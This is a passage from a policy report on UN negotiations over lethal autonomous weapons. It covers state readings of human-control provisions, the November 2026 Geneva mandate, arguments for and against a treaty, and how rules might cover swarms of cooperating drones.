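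Turkey reads the paragraph on control more permissively. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the group that the paragraph allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised, and does not require constant direct control. It gave self-protection and navigation as examples. A state could use the same reasoning to defend an attack program with very wide parameters. The elements therefore allow control before launch in principle but do not specify how narrow the limits must be.

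In den Bosch also put two understandings of the definition on record. First, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended, which counts against the reading that only weapons designed to kill are covered. Second, the exception for a "specific group of targets" applies to a group that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the machine finds its members, the weapon still falls under the definition. The drone over the farmland would be covered, since its commander chose launchers as a class. Pakistan had feared that a state could use the exception to escape the rules by defining a group by its clothing or weapons. The chair's statement addresses that fear, but he gave it orally, and a future government may prefer its own reading of the text.

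### The mandate of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November and gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. Anews reports that this could include a binding protocol. The work should therefore end in 2028, with the instrument's legal force still undecided.

The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries wanted negotiations on a binding ban and that the United States was among those that opposed such a mandate. Yeni Şafak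 also names Russia as an opponent. The convention works by consensus, so a text fails if any party formally objects.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch already expected in March that states would miss that deadline. The mandate commits states to produce a text rather than just continue discussions, but a state that opposes binding rules can still object when the group makes its recommendation.

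### A treaty or existing law

The ICRC argues that existing law needs new rules, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It doubts that such weapons could be used in realistic combat without serious risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire them. A ban could prevent production and trade before any unlawful attack, while the rules on distinction and proportionality apply mainly to each use of a weapon.

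Supporters of a treaty also want common standards. According to the United Nations, Austria told the preparatory meeting that many separate national interpretations might undermine the law. Some states see gaps in accountability because the law imposes duties on states and individuals but not on machines. This argument is weaker than the others because a treaty would not make a drone answerable either, though it could require named people to approve, test and record more than they must now.

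The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough, as The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports. At the preparatory meeting, Russia argued that the law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons may reduce harm, that nobody has made a convincing case for preventive bans, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Oktenli partly agrees. He thinks the law needs to be applied earlier rather than rewritten, since a reviewer can already examine a composition rule.

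The case against a treaty has some force. An attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used, and a treaty would not bind the powers that refuse to join. States may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened, as several European countries have left the landmine ban because of Russia. But the argument relies on duties that not all states accept. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and said in September that it would conduct legal reviews only according to its own obligations. It added that agreeing to the elements did not mean accepting them as customary law binding on all states. If Russia alone decides what counts as human control over its drones, outsiders have little basis for criticizing its decision.

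A treaty that only repeated existing law would change little. Banning attacks on people, requiring joint tests and obliging states to preserve records would change much more, which makes these rules harder to agree on. If the Geneva process fails, willing states may write a treaty elsewhere, as In den Bosch warned in March. Such a treaty could influence manufacturers and allies, but at first it would probably leave out the countries with the most advanced weapons.

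### Several machines under one set of rules

In February 2025 the campaign group Article 36 (2025) warned that defining an autonomous weapon system as "an integrated combination" might seem to require every function to be in one physical unit. The December draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses the phrase "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that wording, a scout, a coordinating drone and a striker that fly separately can together form one weapon system.

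This applies the rules to the group but gives little guidance on how the group should decide. The chair's summary of the September elements does not mention a composition rule, joint tests of the machines, or a person who can veto their joint decision. The general requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects could be read to include all three, but a state that wanted to avoid joint tests could read it more narrowly.

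American policy has a similar gap. Reviewers can assess and test a swarm as one system, but the directive has no separate rule for combining systems, and a unit in the field may connect machines that officials approved one by one. The duty to retest would help only if officials counted the new connection as a change to the system. Software that only recommends targets would still not need the special approvals for autonomous weapons.

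Carey's ratings have the same problem. Suppose a scout is certified only to film, while a striker may attack launchers by itself. If the striker attacks based on the scout's label, its certificate means little, because testers judged the striker using its own camera. The army could limit the pair to the lower of the two ratings or certify them together. Joint certification soon becomes expensive, since five types of machine can form 26 different combinations of two or more types. A commander could instead permit the few combinations that testers have examined and block the rest in software. If an untested pair later killed someone, investigators could use the signature on that list to identify whom to question.
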